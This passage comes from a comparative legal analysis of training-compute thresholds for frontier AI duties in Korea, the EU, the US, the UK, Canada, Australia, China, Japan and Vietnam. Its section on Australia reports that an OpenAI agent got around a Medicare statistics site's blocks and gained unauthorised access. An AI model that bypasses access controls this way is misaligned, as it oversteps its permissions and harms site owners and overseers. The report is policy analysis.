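Article 75 of the Korean constitution allows the President to issue decrees on matters that an Act delegates "with the scope specifically defined", and on matters necessary to enforce an Act. The Constitutional Court has interpreted the quoted phrase to mean that people must be able to predict the outline of the decree from the Act, though it is less strict about technical subjects that change quickly.

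On a narrow reading, the two conditions are invalid. Words like "exceeding" make sense only for a quantity, and an AI's risk is not an amount of compute. The Assembly decided that every AI above a certain level of compute should be subject to the duty, and left the government to choose the level. The government changed that decision by exempting some AI above the level. No one could have predicted from the Act that the decree would make the duty depend on whether an AI's technology was state of the art.

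A broader reading allows the conditions because they only reduce the burden on companies. Under Article 37(2) of the constitution, the state may restrict people's rights only by an Act, which is a good reason to stop a decree from extending a duty but a weaker reason to stop it from narrowing one. The government could also have exempted every developer by setting the figure at 10^28, so it seems odd that it may not exempt only those whose AI is harmless. On this view, the conditions help the decree enforce the Act sensibly, since requiring companies to manage risks that hardly exist does little for safety.

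The narrow reading fits the wording better. The argument from 10^28 shows that the government has wide discretion over the number, but the same number applies to every developer. Deciding which AI is dangerous enough to regulate is a different kind of choice. Still, a court might be reluctant to strike down conditions that make the duty more proportionate and harm no company.

Korean courts review the legality of a decree when the outcome of a case depends on it, but it isn't obvious who would challenge the decree's conditions. An exempt developer has no reason to. A developer that MSIT orders to comply would want to keep the conditions, because failing one of them would be its best defence, and MSIT is unlikely to challenge its own decree. The most likely challenger may be someone who is injured by an AI trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs and sues its developer for neglecting the safety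 duty. If the developer argues that the AI was not state of the art, the injured person could challenge the conditions.

If the challenge succeeded, the effect would depend on how much of the decree the court struck down. If it struck down only the two conditions, the duty would apply to every AI trained with at least 10^26 FLOPs, including a weather model used only for planning leisure activities. If it struck down the whole provision, there would be no compute threshold, and Article 32 would apply to nothing until the government issued a new one.

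The question of whether the decree may add two of the three conditions seems to have attracted little attention. BSA criticises much else in the rules, but its August 2026 comment lists the conditions without raising the question. DLA Piper attributes all three to the Act itself, so its readers would have no reason to ask. The government adopted the conditions, so it evidently considers them lawful, but it does not appear to have explained why. Courts have had little opportunity to rule, because MSIT has largely suspended investigations and orders until at least January 2027. Choi Kyoungjin, a Gachon University scholar who heads an AI association, has criticised the Act's unclear wording, but Choi's main example in Financial News is the definition of high-impact AI.

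The Assembly could remove the doubt by writing the two conditions into Article 32(1) or by expressly letting the decree take account of technology and risk.

### How much the notice may decide

A similar question arises about the notice. According to BSA, Article 32(3) leaves it to set the specific methods of carrying out the duty. Instructions for writing a risk assessment are clearly methods. But the draft notice also determines which computation counts and when a company that modifies an AI takes over the duty, and so it affects who has the duty at all.

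Korea's Framework Act on Administrative Regulations allows a notice to contain regulatory details only if a higher rule specifically delegates them and they are technical or minor matters that the higher rule could not reasonably cover. The counting rule has a good chance of passing this test. The National Assembly is unlikely to debate details such as whether recomputation in the backward pass should count, and training methods change too fast for a statute to list them. The rule on modified AI is less technical because it determines which company is responsible for a whole AI, and that sort of choice usually belongs in an Act or at least a decree.

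Both rules would have a firmer legal basis if the decree expressly delegated them to the notice. Alternatively, MSIT could move the definition of a substantial modification from the notice into the decree, as it seems to have done with the technology and risk conditions.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Neither of this year's amendments seems to have changed the safety duty in Article 32. The amended Act, promulgated on 20 January, has three new articles, one on help with the cost of using AI (Article 17-2) and two on research institutes (Articles 22-2 and 22-3). Article 32 has the same heading in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's table of contents for the amended Act as in its table for the original (KLRI 2025). The text under that heading could still have changed, but DLA Piper's list of the main changes does not include the article. The list covers a definition of training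 data, a new name and wider mandate for the National AI Committee, and stronger protection for vulnerable groups in impact assessments.

The July amendment to the decree specified the details of the new provisions, and Shin & Kim's summary of the draft does not mention compute.

Assembly members introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). On 7 August, seven were in committee and two were open for public comment. The most relevant bill, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage "high-risk" models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the current law has only general rules on high-impact AI. That argument overlooks Article 32, but they still have a point, because Article 32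 doesn't let the government regulate a dangerous model below 10^26 FLOPs. The bill seems to provide a power like the European Commission's to designate models below the EU threshold.

### The study group and the delayed notice

MSIT may soon propose changes of its own. The study group it set up in late March has about 50 members in three panels. ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026) reports that a smaller working group began turning the discussions into draft articles in September. The working group includes the panel heads because the organisers felt that written minutes would not fully convey what members had meant. Where the panels disagree sharply, it may draft two versions of an article without choosing between them. MSIT planned to pursue reform in the fourth quarter of 2026, after consulting other parts of government.

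It is unclear how much of this concerns compute. BSA expects the group to reconsider the compute criterion and who should bear the duty. ZDNet Korea names AI agents and robots among the newer subjects and does not mention Article 32, though one of its March headlines listed safety among the parts of the Act under review.

BSA asked MSIT to postpone the notice until the group had finished and any amendments were final, and then to consult again on a revised draft. It cited the cost of preparing for rules that might soon change, and argued that a binding notice would prejudge the group's work. For example, defining in detail how to add up compute would suggest that MSIT had already decided to keep compute as the test.

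This is a weak objection to the counting rule. Compute is the test today, and a ministry can explain how to apply the current law without opposing a change to it. BSA also complains that companies can't tell which activities count, a problem that a better notice would solve and a delay would prolong. The case for delay is stronger for the incident reports. Companies would have to build procedures and train staff to meet the 24-hour deadline, and there is less reason to hurry while enforcement is largely on hold.

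The grace period could end before the reform is complete. MSIT has promised it only until 22 January 2027. Even if the Assembly amended Article 32 on the last day of 2026, a new decree that followed the previous amendment's timetable would not be ready until July 2027. Unless MSIT extended the grace period, companies near the threshold would spend about half a year under an enforceable duty without a binding rule on how to count compute. MSIT could avoid this by issuing the counting rule now and leaving incident reporting until after the review.

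MSIT does not seem to have answered BSA publicly or issued the notice since August, and the review does not seem to have led to an amendment of Article 32 so far. The one hint about the review's direction comes from the National AI Strategy Committee, which adopted principles for all AI legislation on 6 November (summarised in 김 (2026), *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Under these principles, ministries should amend existing laws or lower-ranking rules before proposing new laws, and should clarify companies' present duties rather than add to them. Defining "material contribution" would fit these principles well. However, the committee also wants quick legislation if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life or fundamental rights that existing laws can't deal with.

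### How the EU and American states revise their figures

The EU put its figure of 10^25 in the AI Act, and Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission does this by a delegated act, a binding measure that takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend the period by another three months. The Korean National Assembly has no such veto over the decree.

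The power to change a threshold may go unused. The European Commission, for example, had apparently not changed the EU Act's figure by late 2026. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment, and that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

The EU's counting rules are easier to change than Korea's will be, because they are in guidelines that the Commission can replace, but those guidelines don't bind developers or courts. Under Article 53(5) of the EU Act, the Commission can also adopt delegated acts that set binding measurement methods for the technical documentation developers must keep. Korea, by contrast, is heading for a binding rule on what to count and only advice on how to calculate it.

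California's figure is in the statute, so only the legislature can change it. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year and recommend any changes. It has to consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are sensible, and MSIT appears to have nothing similar to follow when it revises the Korean figure. New York's figure is also in the statute. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish annual reports and appears to have power to make rules, but it could not change the figure by rule.

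The US federal threshold was the easiest to change and the least durable. One president set it by executive order and the next revoked the order, both without a vote in Congress.

### Fast changes and long training runs

Korea's two-month procedure is shorter than many training runs. Suppose a developer starts a 100-day run of 8 × 10^25 FLOPs, expecting to stay below the threshold, and on the same day MSIT proposes lowering the figure to 5 × 10^25. If the change followed the July amendment's timetable, it would take effect on day 61, when the run had used about 4.9 × 10^25 FLOPs. The developer would have to stop within about a day and a half or accept a duty it had not planned for. In the EU, the three-month objection period alone would last until about day 90 of the run. MSIT could protect developers by applying a lower figure only to runs that start after it takes effect, but this would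 exempt runs already in progress, and one of those might be the most dangerous.

Raising the threshold causes no such trouble for companies, so it may deserve more attention from the Assembly. If the government raised it to 10^28, few would object, but a duty the Assembly created would no longer apply to anyone. The Assembly could prevent this by setting a range in the Act, for example from 10^25 to 10^27, and letting the government choose a figure within it by decree. The government could then respond quickly to cheaper training, and would need the Assembly's consent only to go outside the range.

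A range would not be enough if the ministry could get the same result by changing the counting rule. If the final notice required all abandoned runs to be counted, Model M's total would rise by 1.5 × 10^25 FLOPs, enough to take it over the threshold even without its synthetic data. For that developer, the change would be equivalent to lowering the threshold by 15%, and the minister could make it without the Cabinet or the President. Developers should therefore get as much warning of changes to the counting rule as of changes to the figure.

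## Compute tests considered in the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia

South Korea took its 10^26 figure from American law. The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia considered special rules for advanced AI over the same period, but none has put a compute threshold into law. The British and Australian governments raised the possibility in consultation documents in 2024, while the Canadian government wrote rules for general-purpose AI that didn't depend on compute. In November 2026 Australia announced a law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models of the day, but it has so far described those models without a numerical threshold.

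### The United Kingdom

A British government seems to have come closest to a compute test in February 2024, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation. The Conservative government of the time was considering binding duties for developers of highly capable general-purpose AI. To decide which models the duties would cover, it suggested starting with training compute and results on capability benchmarks as proxies. It wanted thresholds that could change quickly, but gave no figure and no rule on what to count.

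The response also didn't specify how the proxies would combine. If a model had to exceed the thresholds for both, the test would have resembled the Korean one, in which meeting the compute threshold is necessary but not sufficient. If exceeding either threshold was enough, the highly capable chatbot that falls outside the Korean duty at 6 × 10^25 FLOPs could have qualified on its benchmark results. The government was in no hurry to settle this because it didn't intend to legislate until it understood the risks better.

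Labour promised to move faster, and its manifesto for the July 2024 election offered binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech later that month, which set out the new government's legislative plans, repeated the aim but announced no AI bill. Neither text contained a compute figure. In 2025 ministers postponed the law in favour of a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Without agreement on the risks, the government can hardly choose a way to identify the models that pose them.

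A private member's bill from Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, would have created an AI authority and set general principles for businesses that develop or use AI. The House of Lords passed it in May 2024, just before the election ended its progress, and Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025. Neither version had a compute test or became law.

The government has meanwhile turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly aims to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a Cabinet Office press release of 12 October, promises to explore stronger protection against AI that evades human oversight and to look at how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. South Korea's draft definition of an incident may leave out near misses. The release mentions no compute figure.

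A few days later the government proposed a new clause for the same bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If that is right, Britain may not need a threshold, since ministers could choose companies individually, including one whose model was dangerous despite modest training compute. But without a threshold, a developer could not tell from its training plans whether it would be inspected.

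For now Britain relies on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models with the developers' cooperation. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined how well this works. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concludes that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents. It identifies ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment.

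One of the ten gaps is the lack of "risk thresholds", which define how much danger is acceptable, such as how much help with a biological weapon a model may give before its developer has to withhold it. They are easy to confuse with compute thresholds, which only determine which models someone has to examine. The committee doesn't list the lack of a method for deciding which models are frontier models, although any law that filled the other gaps would need one.

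Ministers' main argument against acting alone is that AI crosses borders. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech from the day of the press release, the AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said that openly distributed models make it impossible for a country to isolate itself. Britain plans to make AI a central subject of its G20 presidency in 2027. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (*Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, Constantin, 2026).

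How convincing this argument is depends on what the law would require. If Britain copied California's threshold and reporting duties, the largest developers would already be doing most of what the law required and would have little reason to withhold their models. They would have more reason if the government could test every model before release or stop a launch. But the clause that Reynolds's own government proposed in October might also give them more reason, and Reynolds objects to having a law at all, whether or not it uses compute.

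### Canada

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. It would have placed duties on those responsible for "high-impact systems" and left the criteria for such systems to later regulations. The government could therefore have chosen compute as a criterion without going back to Parliament, but it showed no sign of wanting to. A companion paper of March 2023 listed the factors the government expected to consider, including the severity of possible harm, the scale of use and whether people could opt out.

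The bill was built around particular uses of AI, so it was a poor fit for ChatGPT, which appeared five months later. In November 2023 the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the House of Commons industry committee amendments that listed the high-impact uses in the Act and added separate duties for general-purpose systems. The amendments defined a general-purpose system as one designed to be used or adapted for many fields and purposes, including some its developer had not thought of. The developer of such a system would have had to assess and reduce its risks before offering it commercially.

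The definition had no minimum size, so it would have treated Model M, the hypothetical language model trained with around 10^26 FLOPs, the same as a chatbot trained with a thousandth as much compute. This would have avoided disputes about synthetic data and abandoned runs, but it would also have put many small developers under the same duties as the largest ones. The weather model that is hard to classify in Korea would have been outside the category because it has only one purpose, though a high-impact use might still have brought it under the Act.

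The committee began its clause-by-clause review of Bill C-27 in April 2024 but got stuck on the privacy provisions, which came first. It had not reached AIDA when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025 and the whole bill lapsed, so no compute test that witnesses proposed could have had any effect. That left a voluntary code from September 2023 for companies with advanced generative AI. The code includes extra measures for systems available to the public, and it also has no compute figure.

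The government that took office in 2025 didn't revive AIDA. In June 2025 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada had focused too much on warnings and regulation and should pay more attention to AI's economic benefits. On 10 June 2026 the government introduced a narrower bill, C-34, which would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots, according to Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) explains that the companies would have to lower the risk of harmful content and have protocols for users in crisis, such as those who talk about suicide.

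Bill C-34 is only loosely a successor to AIDA, because it regulates a kind of product. A companionship app for teenagers could fall under it even if the underlying model took 10^23 FLOPs to train, a thousandth of the Korean threshold. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOPs and used it only for its own research would apparently have no duties under the bill. Training compute would be a poor way to identify the chatbots the bill targets, since the harm depends on who is talking to them and about what.

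Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, told The Canadian Press that the bill's effectiveness depends on how the government works out the details. *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Solomon has since confirmed that Canada will have a powerful technology regulator. Solomon emphasises working with other countries on the safety of the most advanced models. He met foreign counterparts in September, after Prime Minister Mark Carney had raised the subject with other leaders, according to *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

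### Australia's 2024 proposals

In a January 2024 document, the Australian government listed frontier models among the risks that existing law did not sufficiently address, according to the law firm Mallesons' summary, *Australian Government interim response on the regulation of AI*. In September 2024 the industry department followed with a proposals paper on ten mandatory "guardrails", such as testing, human oversight and record-keeping.

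The paper would have applied the guardrails to AI in high-risk settings and to general-purpose models. It proposed a set of principles for deciding which settings were high-risk. Mallesons' *AI regulation is coming to Australia* lists possible harm to people's rights, physical or mental health, and legal position. General-purpose models are difficult to judge on such principles because nobody can foresee all their uses. The paper therefore defined these models by their adaptability to many purposes, much as Canada had, and proposed applying the guardrails to all of them.

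It also asked whether a narrower test would be better. One consultation question was whether to identify high-risk general-purpose models by the same principles, by technical capability such as a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPs, or by other means such as the advice of a scientific panel. These seem to be the only compute figures that any of the three governments published. They were given as examples, with no rule for how to count compute.

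A submission, *Mandatory Guardrails*, supported meaningful obligations for developers of frontier systems and praised the paper for taking catastrophic risks seriously. The consultation closed on 4 October 2024. The government had offered three legal options. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, it could adapt the existing rules for each sector, pass a framework law that would amend them together, or pass a single AI Act with its own regulator.

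The Australian government adopted none of these options. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and avoided standalone AI legislation, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The question of whether to use a compute test lapsed with the rest of the proposed guardrails, and the government doesn't seem to have said what it thought of the two figures. The plan instead provided for an AI Safety Institute to test new models and advise existing regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

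### Australia's planned frontier AI law

The policy changed within a year. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*, another law firm's commentary, interprets a July 2026 speech by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as a signal that AI companies would have to meet conditions to enter the Australian market. In September, OpenAI told the government that on 18 June one of its AI agents had gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) explains that the agent was researching public spending on medicines and got around the site's blocks. It obtained no personal details. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that OpenAI had sent its report to a generic public inbox.

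On 10 November Albanese announced a law with six duties for frontier AI companies:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- keep up with the standards as they change.

A new regulator would enforce the duties and could impose significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. Some of these go beyond the six duties. EconoTimes mentions a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, which the government has agreed only to examine.

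The law would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Official documents use "frontier AI" to mean the most advanced models possible with today's technology, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Businesses that only use such models are not the main target, but general consumer, privacy and workplace safety laws still apply to them, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*.

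This definition does not use compute. It closely resembles the Korean condition that an AI use state-of-the-art technology, and it has the same weaknesses. Korea's compute threshold at least excludes most AI before anyone has to judge whether it is state of the art. An Australian developer of a model like Model M would have to compare it with every rival's latest release, and the result could change between the start of training and launch.

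The wording refers to companies as well as models. A company that makes one of the world's best models usually sells several smaller ones, and the announcement doesn't make clear whether the duties would extend to those. The phrase "operate in Australia" is just as uncertain. It obviously includes selling subscriptions there, but an agent can reach an Australian website from anywhere, so the developer of the next agent to do so may have no Australian business.

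Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) describes the early advice of a joint parliamentary committee. In October, the committee proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving Australia's security agencies early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in the country. That condition depends on where a model is trained, regardless of the compute used, so it would not cover models trained abroad. The committee's final report in November again recommended conditions on training advanced models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. The government has not adopted these recommendations as part of the six duties.

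No bill existed when Albanese made the announcement. ZDNet Korea reported a few days later that the government would settle the coverage criteria and timetable later. The government has promised further consultation and has not yet set the penalties or defined "rapidly" for incident reports. The bill or the standards made under it could still include a compute threshold.

EconoTimes writes that the government has set no date for introducing the bill, whereas Mills expects legislation in early 2027. These accounts may be compatible. According to So, the six duties will go into a wider bill on AI standards that also covers data centres and copyright, and Mills expects the data-centre legislation in early 2027. Even so, companies would probably have no duties until well into 2027, because Parliament has to pass the bill and the government has to set up the regulator.

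### The reasons for having a number or not

None of the three governments seems to have rejected compute because it is a poor measure. Britain's Conservative government thought compute useful alongside benchmarks but postponed choosing a test because it didn't yet want a law. Its successors have worried about acting alone and losing access to models. Canada first preferred to regulate by use and by generality, then turned to the harm chatbots do to their users. Australia dropped its question about thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP when it decided against a separate AI law.

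The British worry about access would also apply to Korea, which is a smaller market. MSIT in effect addressed it by choosing the higher of the two foreign thresholds and a light duty. Few companies would leave a country over small fines and a requirement to submit results. Britain could have done the same, but a law as light as Korea's would leave several of the gaps the Commons committee identified, such as the lack of a power to stop a dangerous model.

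Australia's change of mind shows why a government can make considerable progress on AI regulation without a compute threshold. The Medicare breach was an argument for incident reports and outside evaluation, and it involved OpenAI, which any definition of a frontier company would include. The definition matters in less obvious cases, such as a start-up whose best model is six months behind OpenAI's. With a compute threshold and a clear counting rule, the start-up could work out whether it was covered before it began training, but under the wording Australia has published so far, it would have to ask the regulator.

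## Laws and drafts in China, Japan, Vietnam and Brazil

China, Japan, Vietnam and Brazil have all considered special duties for powerful AI, but none of the main texts contains a figure for training compute. Vietnam came closest with a draft law of October 2025 that provided for a compute threshold and left the number to the government, but the law that the National Assembly passed two months later has no compute threshold. The Chinese and Brazilian texts refer to scale or risk in general terms and leave the decision to regulators. Japan's law has no category for powerful AI.

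### China's scholars' draft

In March 2024 seven Chinese experts, most of them legal scholars, published a complete draft AI law as a suggestion to the legislature. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) would create a category of "critical AI" with extra duties. Under Article 50, the category includes AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models whose compute, parameters and scale of use reach "a certain level". Other laws could add to the category.

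The category therefore refers to compute, parameters and use, but the draft gives no figure for any of them. It also doesn't specify that "compute" means training compute, so the word could include the computation used to run the model. It is unclear whether a model must qualify on all three measures or only one. If all three are required, a very large unreleased model would fall outside the category because hardly anyone uses it. If one is enough, a small but popular model could be critical.

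The draft also doesn't specify whether to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model or only those active for each token.

Under Articles 61 and 62 of the Chinese draft, the authorities would set grading standards, adjust them as technology changed, decide which AI was critical and announce the results. A provider would have to register within seven working days of receiving notice. In Korea, by contrast, the developer first judges for itself whether the safety duty applies. The Chinese procedure would spare developers that judgement, but the authorities would need to know how much compute each developer had used. The draft does not seem to require anyone to report this beforehand, so the authorities would have to use their general powers to question companies and inspect records.

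Under the draft, developers and providers of critical AI would have to set up a security management unit, assess risks at least once a year and prepare an emergency plan. If critical AI caused damage, its provider would be liable unless the provider could prove it was not at fault. For serious violations, the draft allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. At the May 2024 exchange rate, 50 million yuan was about US$6.9 million, more than 300 times the maximum fine for disobeying an order under Korea's AI Basic Act.

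However, Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" from the whole law. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, so this exception could exempt much of the AI that the category seems designed for. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is a Chinese model with published parameters. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, give DeepSeek's own figure for its main training run, 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. An H800 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so at 40% utilisation the run took

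2.788 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^24 FLOPs

or 4% of the Korean threshold. A Chinese regulator that wanted to include such a model would have to set the level of compute far below 10^26 or rely on parameters and use, and would also have to decide that publishing the parameters did not make the model "free and open-source".

The draft has no legal force. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted. The government's own plans for an AI law were tentative. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law as a preparatory project, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. China does not seem to have passed a general AI law since.

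### China's safety frameworks and binding rules

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Both are guidance and create no penalties. The 2024 version comes closer to a compute test than the scholars' draft. It recommends registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, as well as systems used in particular industries. It doesn't specify a figure for either capacity or how to measure them. Measuring "reasoning capacity" would presumably require testing the finished model, so a developer could not tell from its training plans alone whether its system would reach the threshold.

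The 2025 version has principles for grading an AI's risk by the setting in which it is used, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Training compute is not one of these three factors, though it might be evidence of a model's intelligence. A model's grade could also rise without further training if a bank or a power company adopted it.

China's binding rules mostly regulate services. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 with a new article on AI, which supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets no threshold for particular models. Under interim measures from 2023, providers of public generative AI services must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. These duties apply regardless of how much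 compute went into the model.

Chinese regulators do use numerical thresholds when compliance is easy to check. In December 2025 they published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, which would require a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A company can count its users far more easily than it can decide whether an abandoned training run contributed to a model. But a threshold based on users cannot trigger a review of a model before its public release.

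### Japan's outline and its 2025 act

Japan considered imposing special duties on powerful AI developers but then chose a law without such duties. In February 2024, a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an outline for a law on responsible AI. Under the outline, the government would have designated developers of foundation models of a certain scale and purpose. They would have had to test for safety in high-risk areas, share information about risks and report their compliance to the government, with penalties for violations. The outline had no compute figure, so developers would have learned whether the duties applied to them from the government's decision.

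Japan's AI promotion act dropped the designation. It gives the largest developers no special duties, so it needs no test to identify them. The government promulgated the act in June 2025, and it took full effect that September. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, whose account runs to 15 August 2026, the act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure rather than penalties for private companies.

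In *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), business guidelines revised on 31 March 2026, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry explain why they preferred non-binding guidance. Japan hopes AI will make up for the workers it is losing as its population ages. The ministries say that legislation lags behind technology and that rules prescribing conduct in detail may hinder innovation.

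The argument about delay is a good reason to keep a compute figure out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no figure at all, because Korea has put its threshold in a decree that the government can amend in about two months. The argument about innovation is stronger against detailed duties than against a high threshold, which would leave most Japanese companies unaffected. But a government that doesn't want binding duties has little reason to set a threshold, even one that is easy to change.

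The guidelines have a separate category, "advanced AI systems", defined as the most advanced AI systems, including state-of-the-art foundation models and generative AI. The definition comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that Japan started in 2023. It closely resembles the technology condition in the Korean decree and is just as vague, but this matters less because the category carries no legal duties. The guidelines also define training to include both pre-training and post-training, but have no provision for developers to count the operations in either.

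A company that ignores the guidelines mainly risks its reputation. The ministries warn that a company may lose business if the public considers its efforts inadequate. The Hiroshima process also has a reporting system, which is voluntary for developers of models of any scale. By March 2026, 25 organisations had submitted reports, nine of them Japanese companies.

### Vietnam's test of size and use

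Vietnam considered three tests within six months. The first was in Article 43 of the *Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025, English translation by LuatVietnam), which the National Assembly passed on 14 June 2025. It defines a "large-impact" AI system as one that serves multiple purposes and has many users, many parameters and a lot of data. The law gives no figures, but the word "and" implies that a system needs all four features.

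Parameters and training data are also the two inputs to the formula C = 6ND, but a test that considers them separately can give different results from a compute test. Model M, the hypothetical language model used earlier, has 400 billion active parameters and trains on 37.5 trillion tokens in its first run. A model with 50 billion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens would use the same amount of compute, so a compute threshold would treat the two runs alike. Under the Vietnamese wording, the smaller model might be excluded because 50 billion parameters no longer seemed a large number, even though it had trained on eight times as much data.

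The law also did not make clear who could set the missing figures. It directed the government to specify the technical, transparency and security requirements for large-impact systems, but did not expressly delegate the power to define those systems.

The government had little time to resolve this. The chapter on AI took effect on 1 January 2026, and the later AI law annulled it from 1 March, so the definition was in force for only 59 days.

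### The compute threshold Vietnam dropped

Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology published a separate draft AI law in October 2025 and took comments until 20 October, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam draft AI law for consultation released* (2025). Article 22 of the draft, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), offered three ways to identify a general-purpose model with systemic risk:

- its cumulative training compute exceeded a threshold set by the government;
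- it had a significant actual impact in Vietnam, judged by its users, its fields of application or its capacity to spread harmful content;
- the National AI Committee, chaired by the prime minister, designated it on qualitative grounds.

Any one of these criteria would have been enough, which made the draft much closer to EU law than to Korean law, which requires all three of its conditions to be met. The highly capable chatbot trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is exempt from the Korean duty, could have qualified in Vietnam by designation or because of its popularity.

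A provider whose model exceeded the compute threshold would have had to notify the authorities before putting it on the market, and could have argued on technical grounds that it posed no systemic risk. The article gave no similar right to providers whose models qualified through their impact or a designation. Providers of models that posed systemic risk would have had to test them for weaknesses, keep reducing their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks.

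The government would have had six months from the law's effective date to set the figure, and would then have reviewed it periodically. Baker McKenzie gives 1 January 2026 as the planned effective date, so the deadline would have been about the start of July. Until the figure was set, the compute criterion would have had no effect, although the committee could presumably have designated models. The draft article gave no rule on what compute to count, so the government would have had to decide whether to include compute used for synthetic data and failed runs when it set the figure, or leave the question open.

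The National Assembly passed a very different text on 10 December. The *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has no compute threshold and no special duties for general-purpose models. It mentions these models only among the technologies the state should build or support. It is unclear why the legislature dropped the threshold. The final law regulates AI systems according to their possible harm, and without the draft's separate duties for models, a threshold for identifying the largest ones had no function.

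### Vietnam's current rules

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, according to VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation on the government's website. Article 9 classifies AI systems as high, medium or low risk based on their effect on human rights, safety and security, their field of use, their range of users and the scale of their impact. "Scale" here refers to a system's impact after release, so the size of the model does not determine the risk level.

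The government filled in the details with Decree 142, which it issued on 30 April 2026 and which took effect the next day, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* explains that the provider must classify its system before use and is legally responsible for the accuracy of the result. According to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*, the decree applies the classification to a model only when the model is a component of a specific system. This answers, for Vietnam, the question BSA raised about Korea, which was whether duties apply to a model or to the systems built on it.

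Vietnam's prime minister determines which systems are high-risk, and a decision effective from 15 August 2026 lists 46 AI systems, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Existing high-risk systems have until 1 March 2027 to comply, except those in education, health care and banking, which have until September 2027. The list makes the rules more predictable for companies that know how they will use their AI, but it helps developers of general-purpose models less, because their customers may use the models in ways the developers never considered.

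### Brazil's systemic risk

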